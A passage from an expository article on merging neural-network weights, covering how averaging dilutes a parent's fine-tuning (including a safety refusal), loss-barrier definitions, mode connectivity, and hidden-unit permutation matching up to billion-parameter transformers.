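Averaging n parents shrinks a change that only one of them has to 1/n of its size, while a change they all share keeps its full size. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request when some internal score is above zero. The base model's score is −1, one parent's safety fine-tuning adds 3, and the other parents' fine-tuning doesn't change it. If the score responds in proportion to the change in weights, the average of n parents has a score of −1 + 3/n. The merged model therefore still refuses with two parents,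 where the score is 0.5, but complies with four, where it is −0.25.

This loss doesn't depend on interaction between the fine-tunings, so it can occur even when e is zero. A merged model's loss of a parent's ability is therefore not, on its own, evidence of epistasis. The loss can also be easy to reverse. Adding the task vectors with λ = 1 instead of 1/n restores the safety change to its full size and the score to 2. TIES also reduces dilution, because it leaves parents that barely changed a weight out of that weight's average. But larger steps bring back the risk of overshooting, as in the two-weight network. The developer needs a λ large enough to preserve each change and small enough to avoid harmful interactions, and there may not always be one.

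### Other limits of the analogy

Even if we set blending aside, neural networks differ from NK landscapes in ways that mostly weaken the case for unavoidable valleys.

Whether a genotype is a peak depends on which moves are allowed. Trujillo, Banse and Beslon (2022), in *Getting higher on rugged landscapes*, added inversions to simulated evolution on NK landscapes. An inversion flips a stretch of DNA and can change many positions at once. With inversions, the simulated genotypes escaped from peaks where single changes had left them stuck, and reached higher fitness. Training moves all of a network's continuous weights together by small amounts, so a network that would be stuck if only one weight could change at a time may likewise improve.

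Networks also have billions of weights, which offer many more ways around an obstacle. Large measured landscapes in biology give this some support. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) reviews an experiment on more than 260,000 genotypes of a bacterial enzyme involved in antibiotic resistance. The landscape had many local peaks, but many uphill routes still led to the best genotype. Extra dimensions do not guarantee such routes. On a fully random NK landscape, the chance that a given genotype is a peak falls as N grows, but the total number of peaks still rises almost as fast as 2^N. Plain averaging cannot follow a detour even where one exists.

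The interactions in a trained network are not random either. Almost every weight can change the effect of almost every other weight, so counting interactions would put K close to N − 1. On an NK landscape with that K, changing one position gives a fitness unrelated to the previous one. Training could not work on such a landscape, because it relies on small weight changes having small, predictable effects on the loss. The number of interacting weights is therefore a poor guide to how rugged a network's landscape is. The strength and arrangement of the interactions matter more, and researchers have to measure them. Biologists also have to estimate K from data. Kauffman and Weinberger estimated a K of about 40 for antibodies by choosing the value that made simulated evolution take the observed six to eight steps.

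The most important difference for merging may be that fine-tuned models share an ancestor. Suppose two parent genotypes in the NK model differ at a randomly chosen fraction d of their positions. Each contribution to fitness depends on K + 1 positions, so the chance that the parents agree on all of them is about (1 − d)^(K+1). Where they agree, both crossover and averaging leave the contribution unchanged. With K = 10, about 0.05% of contributions are guaranteed to stay unchanged if the parents differ at half their positions, as unrelated genotypes typically do, and about 90% are if the parents differ at 1% of their positions.

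Fine-tuning often shifts most of the weights by a small amount rather than leaving 99% of them unchanged, so the calculation applies only loosely. But it fits Song and Zheng's report that models fine-tuned from one base model average better than separately trained networks. On a single NK landscape, where K is fixed, mixing two distant parents can destroy nearly everything that mixing two close relatives would preserve.

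## Loss barriers: when the point between two good models is worse than both

The NK model doesn't define a fitness for the average of two genotypes, but a neural network has a loss at every setting of its weights. Researchers can therefore move from one trained model to another in small steps and measure the loss at each step. The second premise of the argument against merging is that the points between two good models are worse than both, meaning that the loss at those points is higher than at either end.

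### Convexity

A loss L is convex if, for all sets of weights W₁ and W₂ and every α between 0 and 1,

L((1 − α)W₁ + αW₂) ≤ (1 − α)L(W₁) + αL(W₂)

The left side is the loss of a weighted average of two models, and the right side is the same weighted average of their losses, which is never higher than the larger loss. If the loss were convex, a weight average could therefore never be worse than both of the original models, and the second premise would be false for every pair.

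Neural networks generally have non-convex losses. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, illustrates non-convexity with a ball that rolls downhill and gets stuck in a hollow above the lowest point. But a loss is non-convex if the convexity inequality fails for even one pair of models, so the inequality may still hold for the two models a developer wants to merge.

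### Two definitions of the loss barrier

Write W_α for the point (1 − α)W₁ + αW₂ on the line between the parents. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, subtract the mean of the parents' losses from the highest loss on the line:

barrier = max L(W_α) − ½[L(W₁) + L(W₂)]

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, subtract a straight-line interpolation between the parents' losses at each point, and then take the largest difference:

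barrier = max {L(W_α) − [(1 − α)L(W₁) + αL(W₂)]}

Both definitions are still in use. For example, *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) subtracts the mean, while Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, subtract the interpolation. The two definitions give the same value when the parents have equal losses, and Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, state the mean-based definition only for parents whose losses are about equal.

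A safe model and a capable model do not meet that condition. On a safety test, the safe parent might have a loss of 0.2 and the capable parent 1.0. The table gives four invented loss curves between them.

| Curve | Safe parent | α = ¼ | α = ½ | α = ¾ | Capable parent | Barrier above the mean | Barrier above the straight line | Rise above the worse parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagging | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
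| Straight | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bulging | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Peaked | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The mean-based barrier is 0.4 for the first three curves, even though the plain average keeps most of the safe parent's advantage on the sagging curve and loses most of it on the bulging one. This barrier is always at least half the gap between the parents' losses, because the line includes the worse parent. Entezari and colleagues chose the other definition so that a loss changing steadily from one parent to the other would count as no barrier.

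Their definition does not quite match the second premise either. It gives the bulging curve a barrier of 0.3, although no point on that curve is worse than both parents. Only the last column, which subtracts the worse parent's loss, tests the premise, and *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) defines barriers this way. When two parents have very different scores, a published "barrier" supports the second premise only if the loss also rises above the worse parent's.

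The size of a barrier can also depend on whether it is measured in loss or accuracy. Ito and colleagues averaged very wide networks that they had trained independently. The averaged networks were nearly as accurate as the originals but had a much higher loss, because averaging had shrunk the outputs layer by layer and left them with too little confidence in their mostly correct answers. Multiplying the final outputs by a single constant, which does not change their answers, brought the loss barrier close to zero.

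A single number also doesn't show how performance changes along the line between two models. Kiss and colleagues matched the hidden units of two image classifiers, then moved the weights of one 10% of the way towards those of the other. Accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average, but fell as they moved closer to the midpoint.

### Why a barrier needs negative curvature

Let m be the midpoint between the parents and d = W₂ − W₁ the difference between them, so that the parents are at m − ½d and m + ½d. Let g be the slope of the loss at m, and H the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves in every direction. If H is the same all along the line, then

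L(W₁) = L(m) − ½g′d + ⅛d′Hd

L(W₂) = L(m) + ½g′d + ⅛d′Hd

(The prime turns a column of numbers into a row, so that g′d and d′Hd are single numbers.) When we average the two lines, the slope terms cancel:

½[L(W₁) + L(W₂)] − L(m) = ⅛d′Hd

The quantity d′Hd is positive if the loss curves upwards along the line, like a valley, and negative if it curves downwards, like a hill. In a valley, the average of two models has a lower loss than the mean of their losses, and the difference quadruples when the distance between the models doubles.

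Curvature varies in real networks, but the formula still holds if we replace d′Hd with a weighted average of its values along the line, with the most weight on the middle. If the curvature is never negative on the line, the loss there is convex and stays at or below the straight-line interpolation. A barrier in Entezari and colleagues' sense therefore requires negative curvature somewhere between the parents. (The mean-based barrier of 0.4 for the sagging curve doesn't, because it comes only from the gap between the parents' scores.)

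Measuring the curvature at the parents may not reveal a loss barrier between them. *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (Singh, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a single weight θ with loss (θ − 1)²(θ + 1)². The loss is 0 at θ = 1 and θ = −1, and 1 halfway between them. The curvature is 8 at both ends and −4 in the middle. Assuming that the curvature is 8 throughout would put the loss at the midpoint 4 below that of the parents, which is impossible because this loss cannot be negative.

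Singh and colleagues derive an estimate with the opposite sign by assuming that both parents are at minima and extrapolating upwards from each. In this example, their formula predicts a barrier of 4, but the true height is 1. Its predictions for real image classifiers were roughly the right size. The same curvature at the parents can therefore suggest either a gain or a barrier, depending on whether the parents share a valley.

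### Removable and irremovable failures

The two-weight network used earlier shows where barriers can come from. Its output is w₁w₂ times the input. Suppose the task is now to return the input unchanged. Then w₁w₂ should equal 1, and the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)².

| Parents | Average | Product | Loss of the average | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | Flip both signs in one parent |
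| (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) | (1.25, 1.25) | 1.5625 | 0.32 | Rescale one parent |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1), trained for opposite tasks | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 on each task | None |

In the first two rows, both parents have zero loss and compute the same function, but their average has a higher loss and computes a different function. On the line between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the two weights are always equal, so the loss follows exactly the curve in Singh and colleagues' example. Flipping both signs in (−1, −1) gives (1, 1) without changing the output. In the second row, multiplying the first weight of (0.5, 2) by 4 and dividing the second by 4 gives (2, 0.5), also without changing the output. Each change makes the two parents in its row identical, which removes the barrier between them.

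The height of such a barrier indicates little about how different the parents are. The parents (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) also compute the same function, but their average has a loss of about 600. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) gives examples in which the barrier has no upper limit. Entezari and colleagues expect mismatched scales to matter little in practice, because training tends to balance the weights. They expect the numbering of hidden units to matter much more, because any numbering is equally likely. Matching the units does not always remove the barrier. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) found no linear connection between fully re-initialised transformers on large datasets, for any of the attention-head orders tested.

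In the third row, one parent has learned to return the input and the other to return its negative. If a merged model has the product p, its losses on the two tasks are (p − 1)² and (p + 1)², which add up to 2p² + 2. The total is never below 2, so no weights can do both tasks. Rescaling, matching or further training cannot help here, because the parents give different answers to the same inputs. Doing both tasks requires either keeping the models separate or adding something to the input that indicates which answer the user wants.

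This permanent failure has no barrier by Entezari and colleagues' definition. On the first task, the loss along the line is 4α², a convex curve that rises from 0 at one parent to 4 at the other. At the midpoint it is 1, below the parents' mean of 2. The second task is the mirror image. Frankle and colleagues' definition gives a barrier of 2 on each task, but only because the parents' losses differ. A merge can therefore fail at both parents' tasks without any barrier, even though a high barrier can be easy to remove.

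### Low-loss curves around a barrier

Two models with a loss barrier on the straight line between them may still be connected by another path with low loss. In the two-weight network, the points with a product of 1 form two curves, one with both weights positive and the other with both negative. The parents (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) are on the same curve, so following it leads from one to the other at zero loss. Even a path of two straight segments that meet at (1, 1) keeps the loss below 0.016. But (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are on different curves, and any continuous path between them must pass through a point where w₁ is 0 and the loss is 1.

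Two groups independently found curved routes between real networks in 2018. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, test error in the middle of the straight line between one pair reached 90%, no better than random guessing. For pairs of two newer designs, the error peaked at 80% and 66%. They then put one bend in the path and repeatedly moved it to lower the loss at a randomly chosen point along the path. The resulting path had almost constant loss and test error.

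In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) connected two trained networks with a chain of intermediate models, then adjusted the chain to pass through low-loss regions. Training loss stayed essentially flat along the chain, and test error rose slightly. The two original networks computed different functions, since the sets of images they got wrong overlapped by at most 70% in the larger architectures. They conjectured that low-loss networks form one connected region rather than many separate valleys.

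If they are right, two good networks seldom sit on isolated peaks like those of an NK landscape. This doesn't help weight averaging, which produces a point on the straight line between the networks rather than on the curve. Draxler and colleagues estimate that finding a curve takes about as much computation as training the network once, so it isn't the kind of low-compute remedy that the fourth premise rules out.

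### When two runs from a shared start become connected

Frankle and colleagues tested how much training two networks must share before the straight line between them has no barrier. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end on the same data, but with different random data orders and image alterations. They measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points between the finished copies, and counted the copies as linearly connected if the highest error was less than 2 percentage points above the mean error of the two copies. For each k, they averaged nine results, three from each of three sets of starting weights.

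| Network | Training images | Copies linearly connected if they split after |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0 steps |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 steps (1.5% of training) |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps (3%) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet, a large photograph collection | 28 passes through the data (16%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18 passes (20%) |

When the copies split at step 0, error on the line between them rose to the level of random guessing for every network but LeNet, so identical starting weights are not enough to prevent a barrier. The figures in the table are for test error. On training error, ResNet-50 needed a longer shared phase, and Inception-v3 did not become connected at any split the researchers tried.

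Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could have explained the result. Frankle and colleagues therefore gave the copies of VGG-16 and ResNet-20 a full training run after the split, however late it came, and the barriers were the same. Yunis ran another control, in which the two runs split at the same time and then saw the same data in the same order, but had not shared their early training. These runs were not linearly connected.

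Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-20 and measured the loss along the line between the two copies as they trained. Copies that split at the start had a wide barrier between them throughout training. When copies split after one or two passes through the training data, a lower barrier appeared within 10 to 20 further passes and persisted. When they split after 15 passes, there was only a small barrier. A developer might therefore be able to detect a barrier long before both models finish training.

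These results give some reason for optimism about fine-tuned models, which share all of their base model's training. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) cites them to justify merging successive fine-tunings of a language model. But Frankle and colleagues trained their copies on the same task and the same data. A safety model and a coding model learn different tasks, so this experiment cannot settle the third premise, that there is a barrier between them.

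Models trained from the same base on the same data can still have a loss barrier between them. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared text classifiers built from the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed, and found large barriers between some pairs. The seed set both the order of the data and the starting weights of a new output layer, so the models did not start out identical.

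### Why connected pairs do not make a convex region

A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Zero barriers between every pair of models in a group don't guarantee that the group lies in a convex low-loss region.

Three models can merge perfectly in every pair and still fail when all three are merged. Suppose they are mixed in proportions a, b and c, which add up to 1, and the loss of the mixture is 27abc. On the line between any two models, the third has a proportion of 0, so the loss is 0. In the equal average of all three, the loss is 27 × ⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓ = 1.

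Juneja and colleagues found a milder version of this in real models. They plotted the loss over flat triangles with a fine-tuned model at each corner. The middle had a small barrier even when the three models handled language in similar ways and were well connected along the edges. Even along a single line, a zero barrier doesn't guarantee that the loss is convex. If the loss runs 1.0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 1.0 from one parent to the other, it never rises above the parents, but it rises by 0.4 between the two low points. Juneja and colleagues therefore also measure the largest barrier on any stretch of the line.

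Two models can each have a low barrier with a third but a high barrier with each other. Sonthalia, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?*, trained a model to have low barriers with 50 others, after matching hidden units, and then tested it against five new ones. On CIFAR-10, its average barrier with the new models was 0.08, compared with 0.38 between two ordinary models. A low-loss region with this property would be shaped like a star, with low loss along the straight lines from the centre to each tip but not from tip to tip.

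There is also evidence that some regions behave as if they were convex. Yunis trained many copies from a shared early phase and found that, if the split came late enough, the centre of the group had a lower loss than the individual models. The split could still come early in training, often before the loss had halved. To establish this, Yunis had to measure mixtures of the whole group, not just pairs. When Cohere averaged six experts, good merges of all fifteen pairs would not have shown that the average of all six was good.

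## Barriers that disappear when hidden units are matched

In the two-weight network, two parents could compute the same function and still have a barrier between them. This can happen in many more ways in larger networks, because the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary.

### Why independently trained networks number their units differently

A hidden unit computes one of a layer's intermediate values. It multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its incoming weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the answer on through its outgoing weights. In many networks this function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Networks have a property called permutation symmetry: if two units in a layer swap places and keep all their weights, the next layer receives the same totals, so the network's output does not change.

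Suppose a network with two ReLU units, each with an outgoing weight of 1, has to return the absolute value of its input. One unit has to respond to positive inputs and the other to negative inputs, but it doesn't matter which unit does which.

| Model | Incoming weight, unit 1 | Incoming weight, unit 2 | Output for 3 | Output for −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First parent | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Second parent | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
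| Weight average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average after renumbering the second parent | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |

In a real network, the random starting weights and the order of the data determine which unit learns which function. A layer of n units has n! possible orderings. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of equivalent orderings at about 10^3498 for a small network with three hidden layers of 512 units, and 10^55109 for ResNet-50. Even if two training runs learned exactly the same units, they would almost never put them in the same order.

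ReLU units also have a rescaling symmetry. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged, just as in the two-weight network.

### The permutation conjecture

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that barriers between networks trained on the same task vanish once permutations are taken into account. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, restate the formal version. For a wide enough architecture, there is a set S of solutions, and stochastic gradient descent (the standard training method, which lowers the loss on small random batches of data) will very probably end at a member of S. Each member has a renumbering that makes

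barrier(renumbered W₁, W₂) ≈ 0

for every W₁ and W₂ in S. The conjecture does not cover narrow networks, or good weights that this kind of training would not find.

The original evidence that matching hidden units removes barriers was weak. Entezari and colleagues compared the barriers between independently trained networks with the barriers between random renumberings of a single network, and a statistical test found no difference. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that the result would be the same if every pair of solutions had a barrier no matter how one numbered the units. The 2021 search for good renumberings took days and lowered most barriers only modestly.

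### Weight matching, step by step

Ainsworth and colleagues found a much faster search. Their weight matching algorithm leaves model A alone and renumbers model B to bring its weights as close as possible to A's:

1. Start with B's units in their original order.
2. Pick a hidden layer at random, and hold the numbering of all other layers fixed.
3. Give every pair of units, i from A and j from B, a similarity score. The score is the product of their incoming weights, summed over all connections, plus the same sum for their outgoing weights.
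4. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, and renumber B's layer accordingly. Standard algorithms solve this step exactly.
5. Repeat for the other layers, and keep going through the network until nothing changes.

Every change raises the total similarity and there are finitely many numberings, so the algorithm must stop. It may not stop at the best numbering, because renumbering one layer changes the scores in the next. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best numbering of all layers together is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case.

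The average of two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet reached 51% accuracy after full matching, which repeats the passes, but only about 7% after a single pass. The algorithm needs no training data and took 33 seconds on one graphics processor for a ResNet-50.

| Network | Task | Barrier after weight matching |
|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | MNIST | Zero |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Remains at normal width, small at 4 times the width |
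| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Remains at normal width, zero at 32 times the width |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 67% lower than without matching, at normal width |

Ainsworth and colleagues also split CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, into two parts. One parent was trained on 20% of the examples from the first 50 classes and 80% of those from the rest, and the other parent was trained on the reverse. After matching, the merged model had a lower test loss than either parent on the full range of classes, though not a higher accuracy. An output ensemble of the same parents did better than the merged model. This experiment comes closer than the others to merging two specialists, but both parents were still trained on the same labels.

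The method failed on narrow networks, on VGG networks trained on MNIST, and on small MNIST networks trained with an unsuitable learning rate. It also failed on ConvNeXt, an image architecture with unusually few permutation symmetries. A good numbering may still exist when the method fails to find one. Ainsworth and colleagues consider the conjecture practically impossible to disprove for any network of realistic width because there are so many possible numberings.

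### When connectivity appears during training

Ainsworth and colleagues could not connect networks early in training. The barrier that remained after matching shrank gradually as training went on, so they concluded that linear mode connectivity emerges from training.

Later evidence suggests that part of this delay comes from the matching algorithm. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, matched two VGG-16 networks at the end of training and applied the same renumbering to saved copies from earlier in the two runs. The error barrier was 3 to 8 percentage points at every stage, compared with about 70 between the finished networks without matching. A good numbering therefore existed early in training, but weight matching could not find one from the early copies themselves until about 80 passes through the data, because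 the method relies on large weights, which appear late in training.

### Variance collapse and the REPAIR correction

Even well-matched networks often average badly if they have many layers. Jordan and colleagues traced much of this to the strength of the signals inside the merged network. Matched units are similar but not identical, and the correlation between their outputs is typically about 0.4. If two units have the same variance and a correlation of r, then

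variance of their average = (1 + r)/2 × variance of each

With r = 0.4, the average has 30% less variance than either unit. Averaging partly cancels whatever the two units do not share, which is a form of the dilution that Jenkin described.

The formula holds exactly only in the first layer, but the loss of variance appears to compound across layers. If each of ten layers kept 70% of the variance it received, less than 3% would remain. Jordan and colleagues found that the variance fell almost to zero by the last layer of an averaged 35-layer network. The final units then give nearly the same output for every input, so the network cannot distinguish between images.

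Their correction, REPAIR, runs training data through both parents and records each unit's mean and standard deviation. It then rescales and shifts the same unit in the merged network so that its mean and standard deviation equal the average of the parents' values. No weights need retraining. This cut the accuracy barrier from 76 to 20 percentage points for matched ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and left a barrier of 1.5 points for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The 51% that Ainsworth and colleagues reported on ImageNet also depends on a similar correction, which they added at Jordan and colleagues' suggestion.

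Most of the 76-point barrier came from signals that were too weak, which is a problem with averaging rather than a conflict between what the two networks had learned. Before the correction, an observer could easily have taken the barrier as proof that the networks were incompatible.

### Width without matching

Ainsworth and colleagues needed very wide networks, and one natural explanation was that having more units gives more possible ways to number them. In 2025, Ito and colleagues tested this by averaging very wide, independently trained networks without matching their hidden units. The fully connected and VGG-11 networks were 16 times the normal width, and ResNet-20 was 32 times the normal width. The table gives the mean accuracy loss at the midpoint, in percentage points, over three merges.

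| Network | Task | Without matching | With weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

Results with matching vary a lot from merge to merge, but matching clearly was not necessary here. Randomly renumbering the units also did little harm.

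This happens because these networks leave most of their width unused. In a given layer, only a few units respond strongly, and two independently trained networks seldom use the same ones. Each network's weights also give almost no response to the other's signals. The averaged network therefore contains both networks side by side at reduced strength and behaves much like an ensemble that averages their outputs. In NK model terms, the parents' groups of interacting positions barely overlap, so mixing does not break them up.

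This depends on strong weight decay, a penalty during training that pulls weights towards zero and leaves fewer units active. Ito and colleagues mostly used a coefficient of 0.003. When they lowered it to 0.0001, large barriers returned for VGG-11 and ResNet-20. Ainsworth and colleagues had removed the barrier between wide ResNet-20 networks by matching hidden units with a coefficient of 0.0005, so matching probably still matters under more ordinary training. The loss barrier also vanishes only after the final outputs are rescaled as described earlier, and all the tasks used small image datasets. The result is more useful as an explanation than as a method, because nobody trains language models at 16 times their usual width to average them.

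### Transformers with billions of weights

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have more symmetries than the networks discussed so far. Their attention layers, which determine how much each word draws on the others, contain several parallel "heads" whose order doesn't matter. Within a head, one can multiply the query weights by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the key weights. Every layer also reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, and one can rotate the coordinates of this list throughout the network without changing the output. Two transformers can therefore differ by continuous rotations as well as by the order of their units.

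*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies these symmetries to pairs of publicly available models. The method starts with weight matching, then repeatedly picks a random point on the line between the two models, measures the loss there, and adjusts both models' rotations and rescalings to lower that loss. These adjustments never change what either model computes. The table gives the loss barriers, measured above the mean loss of the two models.

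| Pair of models | No matching | Weight matching | Learned matching of both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vision transformers | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | – | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face test models, 1.8 billion | 7.50 | – | 0.55 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | – | 1.53 |

Weight matching alone barely reduced the barrier, but the learned version removed 95% of it for the largest Pythia pair and 81% for OLMo. The perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of the midpoint between the two largest Pythia models fell from 558 to 15.7, close to the original models' values of about 13. The matching took about a day on four graphics processors and used hundreds of millions of tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 300 billion for training the Pythia models.

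Adjusting both models gave lower barriers than adjusting only one, even though the study proves that adjusting one can achieve any result that adjusting both can. The barriers that remained after adjusting one model were therefore partly due to the search failing to find a better match.

These pairs are easier to merge than a safe model and a capable one would be. The two Pythia models of each size trained on nearly the same text, one on a collection called the Pile and the other on a deduplicated copy of it. The Hugging Face pair trained on different collections and had a higher barrier than Pythia models of similar size, though its architecture also differs from Pythia's.

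The barriers also measure only how well the models predict text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the method trained its adjustments on the same collection. On other tests, the merged models did far worse than the models they were made from. The table compares a 1-billion-weight Pythia model with midpoint merges.

| Test | Parent | Average without matching | Average after learned matching |
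|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning, two choices) | 70.95 | 54.35 | 56.42 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 83.90 | 35.50 | 64.40 |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 56.73 | 29.08 | 37.16 |

On PIQA, where guessing would score 50, the merged model with a loss barrier of only 0.23 kept little of the parent's ability. Using more data to match the hidden units might restore what was lost, but for now an overseer cannot take a low loss barrier on general text as evidence that specific abilities survived.

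### A small gain near each parent

Kiss and colleagues got a 0.18-point gain by moving 10% of the way towards a matched network. They used ResNet-20 networks at 16 times the normal width, tested on CIFAR-10. The gain was 0.12 points at 8 times the normal width and 0.05 points at 4 times. They call the effect BUMP, for "brief unexpected mid-interpolation peak", although the peaks lie near the two parent networks.

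The gain depends on moving towards a matched, trained network. With the widest networks, the same 10% step towards an unmatched network lowered accuracy by 0.07 points on average, and a step in a random direction had no effect. Adding random noise to a parent's outputs did not reproduce the gain either. The gain was larger for damaged networks. Kiss and colleagues deleted 95% of the weights, which cut average accuracy from 94.5% to 74.6%. Mixing then raised average accuracy by about 1.5 points.

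When the mixture corrected one of the first parent's mistakes, its new answer was hardly more likely to match the second parent's answer than that of an unrelated third network. On average, 40.7 corrections per test set matched the second parent's answers and 39.3 matched the third network's. The peak is therefore weak evidence that mixing in a little of one model can pass its particular knowledge to another.

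### Barriers that renumbering cannot remove

Some pairs of good networks stay disconnected however their hidden units are numbered. Ainsworth and colleagues built such a pair by hand. Each network has two hidden layers of two units and must recognise points whose first coordinate is negative and whose second is positive. One network checks the second coordinate in its first layer and the first coordinate in its second, while the other checks them in the opposite order. Renumbering can only move units within a layer, and none of the four possible numberings removes the barrier.

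Training might rarely produce such pairs, which is why the conjecture covers only solutions found by stochastic gradient descent. The example still shows that two networks can produce the same output for every input but compute it in incompatible ways.

Zhao and colleagues proved in 2025 that barriers can have no upper limit. Their proof assumes that some setting of the weights has zero loss, that the correct outputs are not all zero, and that multiplying the input of the function before the last layer by c multiplies its output by c^k. They start with a zero-loss network, multiply the weights of the second-to-last layer by c, and divide those of the last layer by c^k. The new network computes the same function, but the loss between the two sets of weights grows without limit as c grows.

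A second proof gives the same result even if we can renumber the units between the last two layers, but it does not rule out lowering the barrier by renumbering other layers. Both proofs need weights of unlimited size. If the weights are bounded, the barriers between rescaled copies of a network are too. Since the proofs create the barriers by rescaling, undoing the rescaling removes them. The proofs refute the idea that any two perfect networks are linearly connected, but they do not show that trained networks are incompatible.

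### Matching more than two models

A numbering of hidden units that works for one pair of models may not work for a third model. Sharma and colleagues therefore distinguish two claims. Under weak linear connectivity, any two networks can be connected, but each pair may need its own numbering. Under strong linear connectivity, every network has one numbering that connects it to all the others.

Merging three or more models requires the strong kind, because each model's hidden units can be in only one order when the models are averaged. Matching the models in pairs does not guarantee it. If a unit in model A and a unit in model B each have a correlation of 0.4 with the same unit in model C, their correlation with each other could be anything from −0.68 to 1. So both can be the best available match for C's unit and still match each other poorly.

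To test for strong connectivity, Sharma and colleagues trained three networks, matched A and B separately to C, and measured the barrier between A and B. This barrier was much higher than when they matched A and B directly, but it fell as the networks got wider. They conjecture that very wide networks are strongly connected, and note that better matching algorithms might find suitable numberings for narrower ones.

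They also point out that researchers often misquote the 2021 conjecture as a claim about pairs of networks. The formal version gives each network a single renumbering of its hidden units. If every renumbered solution also belongs to the set S, the formal version implies strong connectivity, for which there is much less evidence than for the pairwise claim.

Ainsworth and colleagues merged five small MNIST networks at once. The merged model had a test loss of 0.073, compared with 0.111 to 0.153 for the original networks, but its accuracy was slightly lower than theirs, at 98.3%. Even strong connectivity would not guarantee a result like this, because it applies only to pairs of networks.

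Sharma and colleagues found that a matching of hidden units computed for one pair of networks also worked for other networks that had split off from the same two training runs, as long as they split off late enough that the networks from each run were linearly connected to one another. If this holds for language models, a developer who wants to merge fine-tunings of two different base models may need to match the base models only once.

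### Ruggedness that comes from labelling

The NK model lacks this symmetry. Position 3 in one genotype corresponds to position 3 in another, and swapping the contents of positions 3 and 7 usually changes fitness. Real genomes are like the NK model in this respect, because members of a species generally carry the same genes in the same places. The closest biological case may be related species whose chromosomes carry the same genes in different orders, which can make their hybrids infertile. But breeders cannot reorder one parent's genes before a cross without affecting the organism, whereas developers can renumber a network's hidden units without changing its output.

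A barrier between two unmatched networks is therefore poor evidence for the second premise, that the points between two good models are worse than both. Most of the barrier between the largest Pythia models came from the choice of coordinates. The premise can still hold where a barrier remains after matching, and the remaining barrier is substantial for narrow networks and for the OLMo pair. The poor scores on PIQA and ARC-Easy suggest that matched averages lose abilities that the text loss does not measure. Renumbering hidden units also cannot reconcile parent models that give different answers to the same input.

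The fourth premise, that no step requiring little time or data avoids the problem, is false for many of these barriers. Weight matching takes seconds or minutes, REPAIR needs some training data but no retraining, and even learned matching of 7-billion-weight models uses a tiny fraction of the original training data. But none of these steps works in every case, and none has yet merged independently trained language models into one that preserves their scores on tests of specific abilities.

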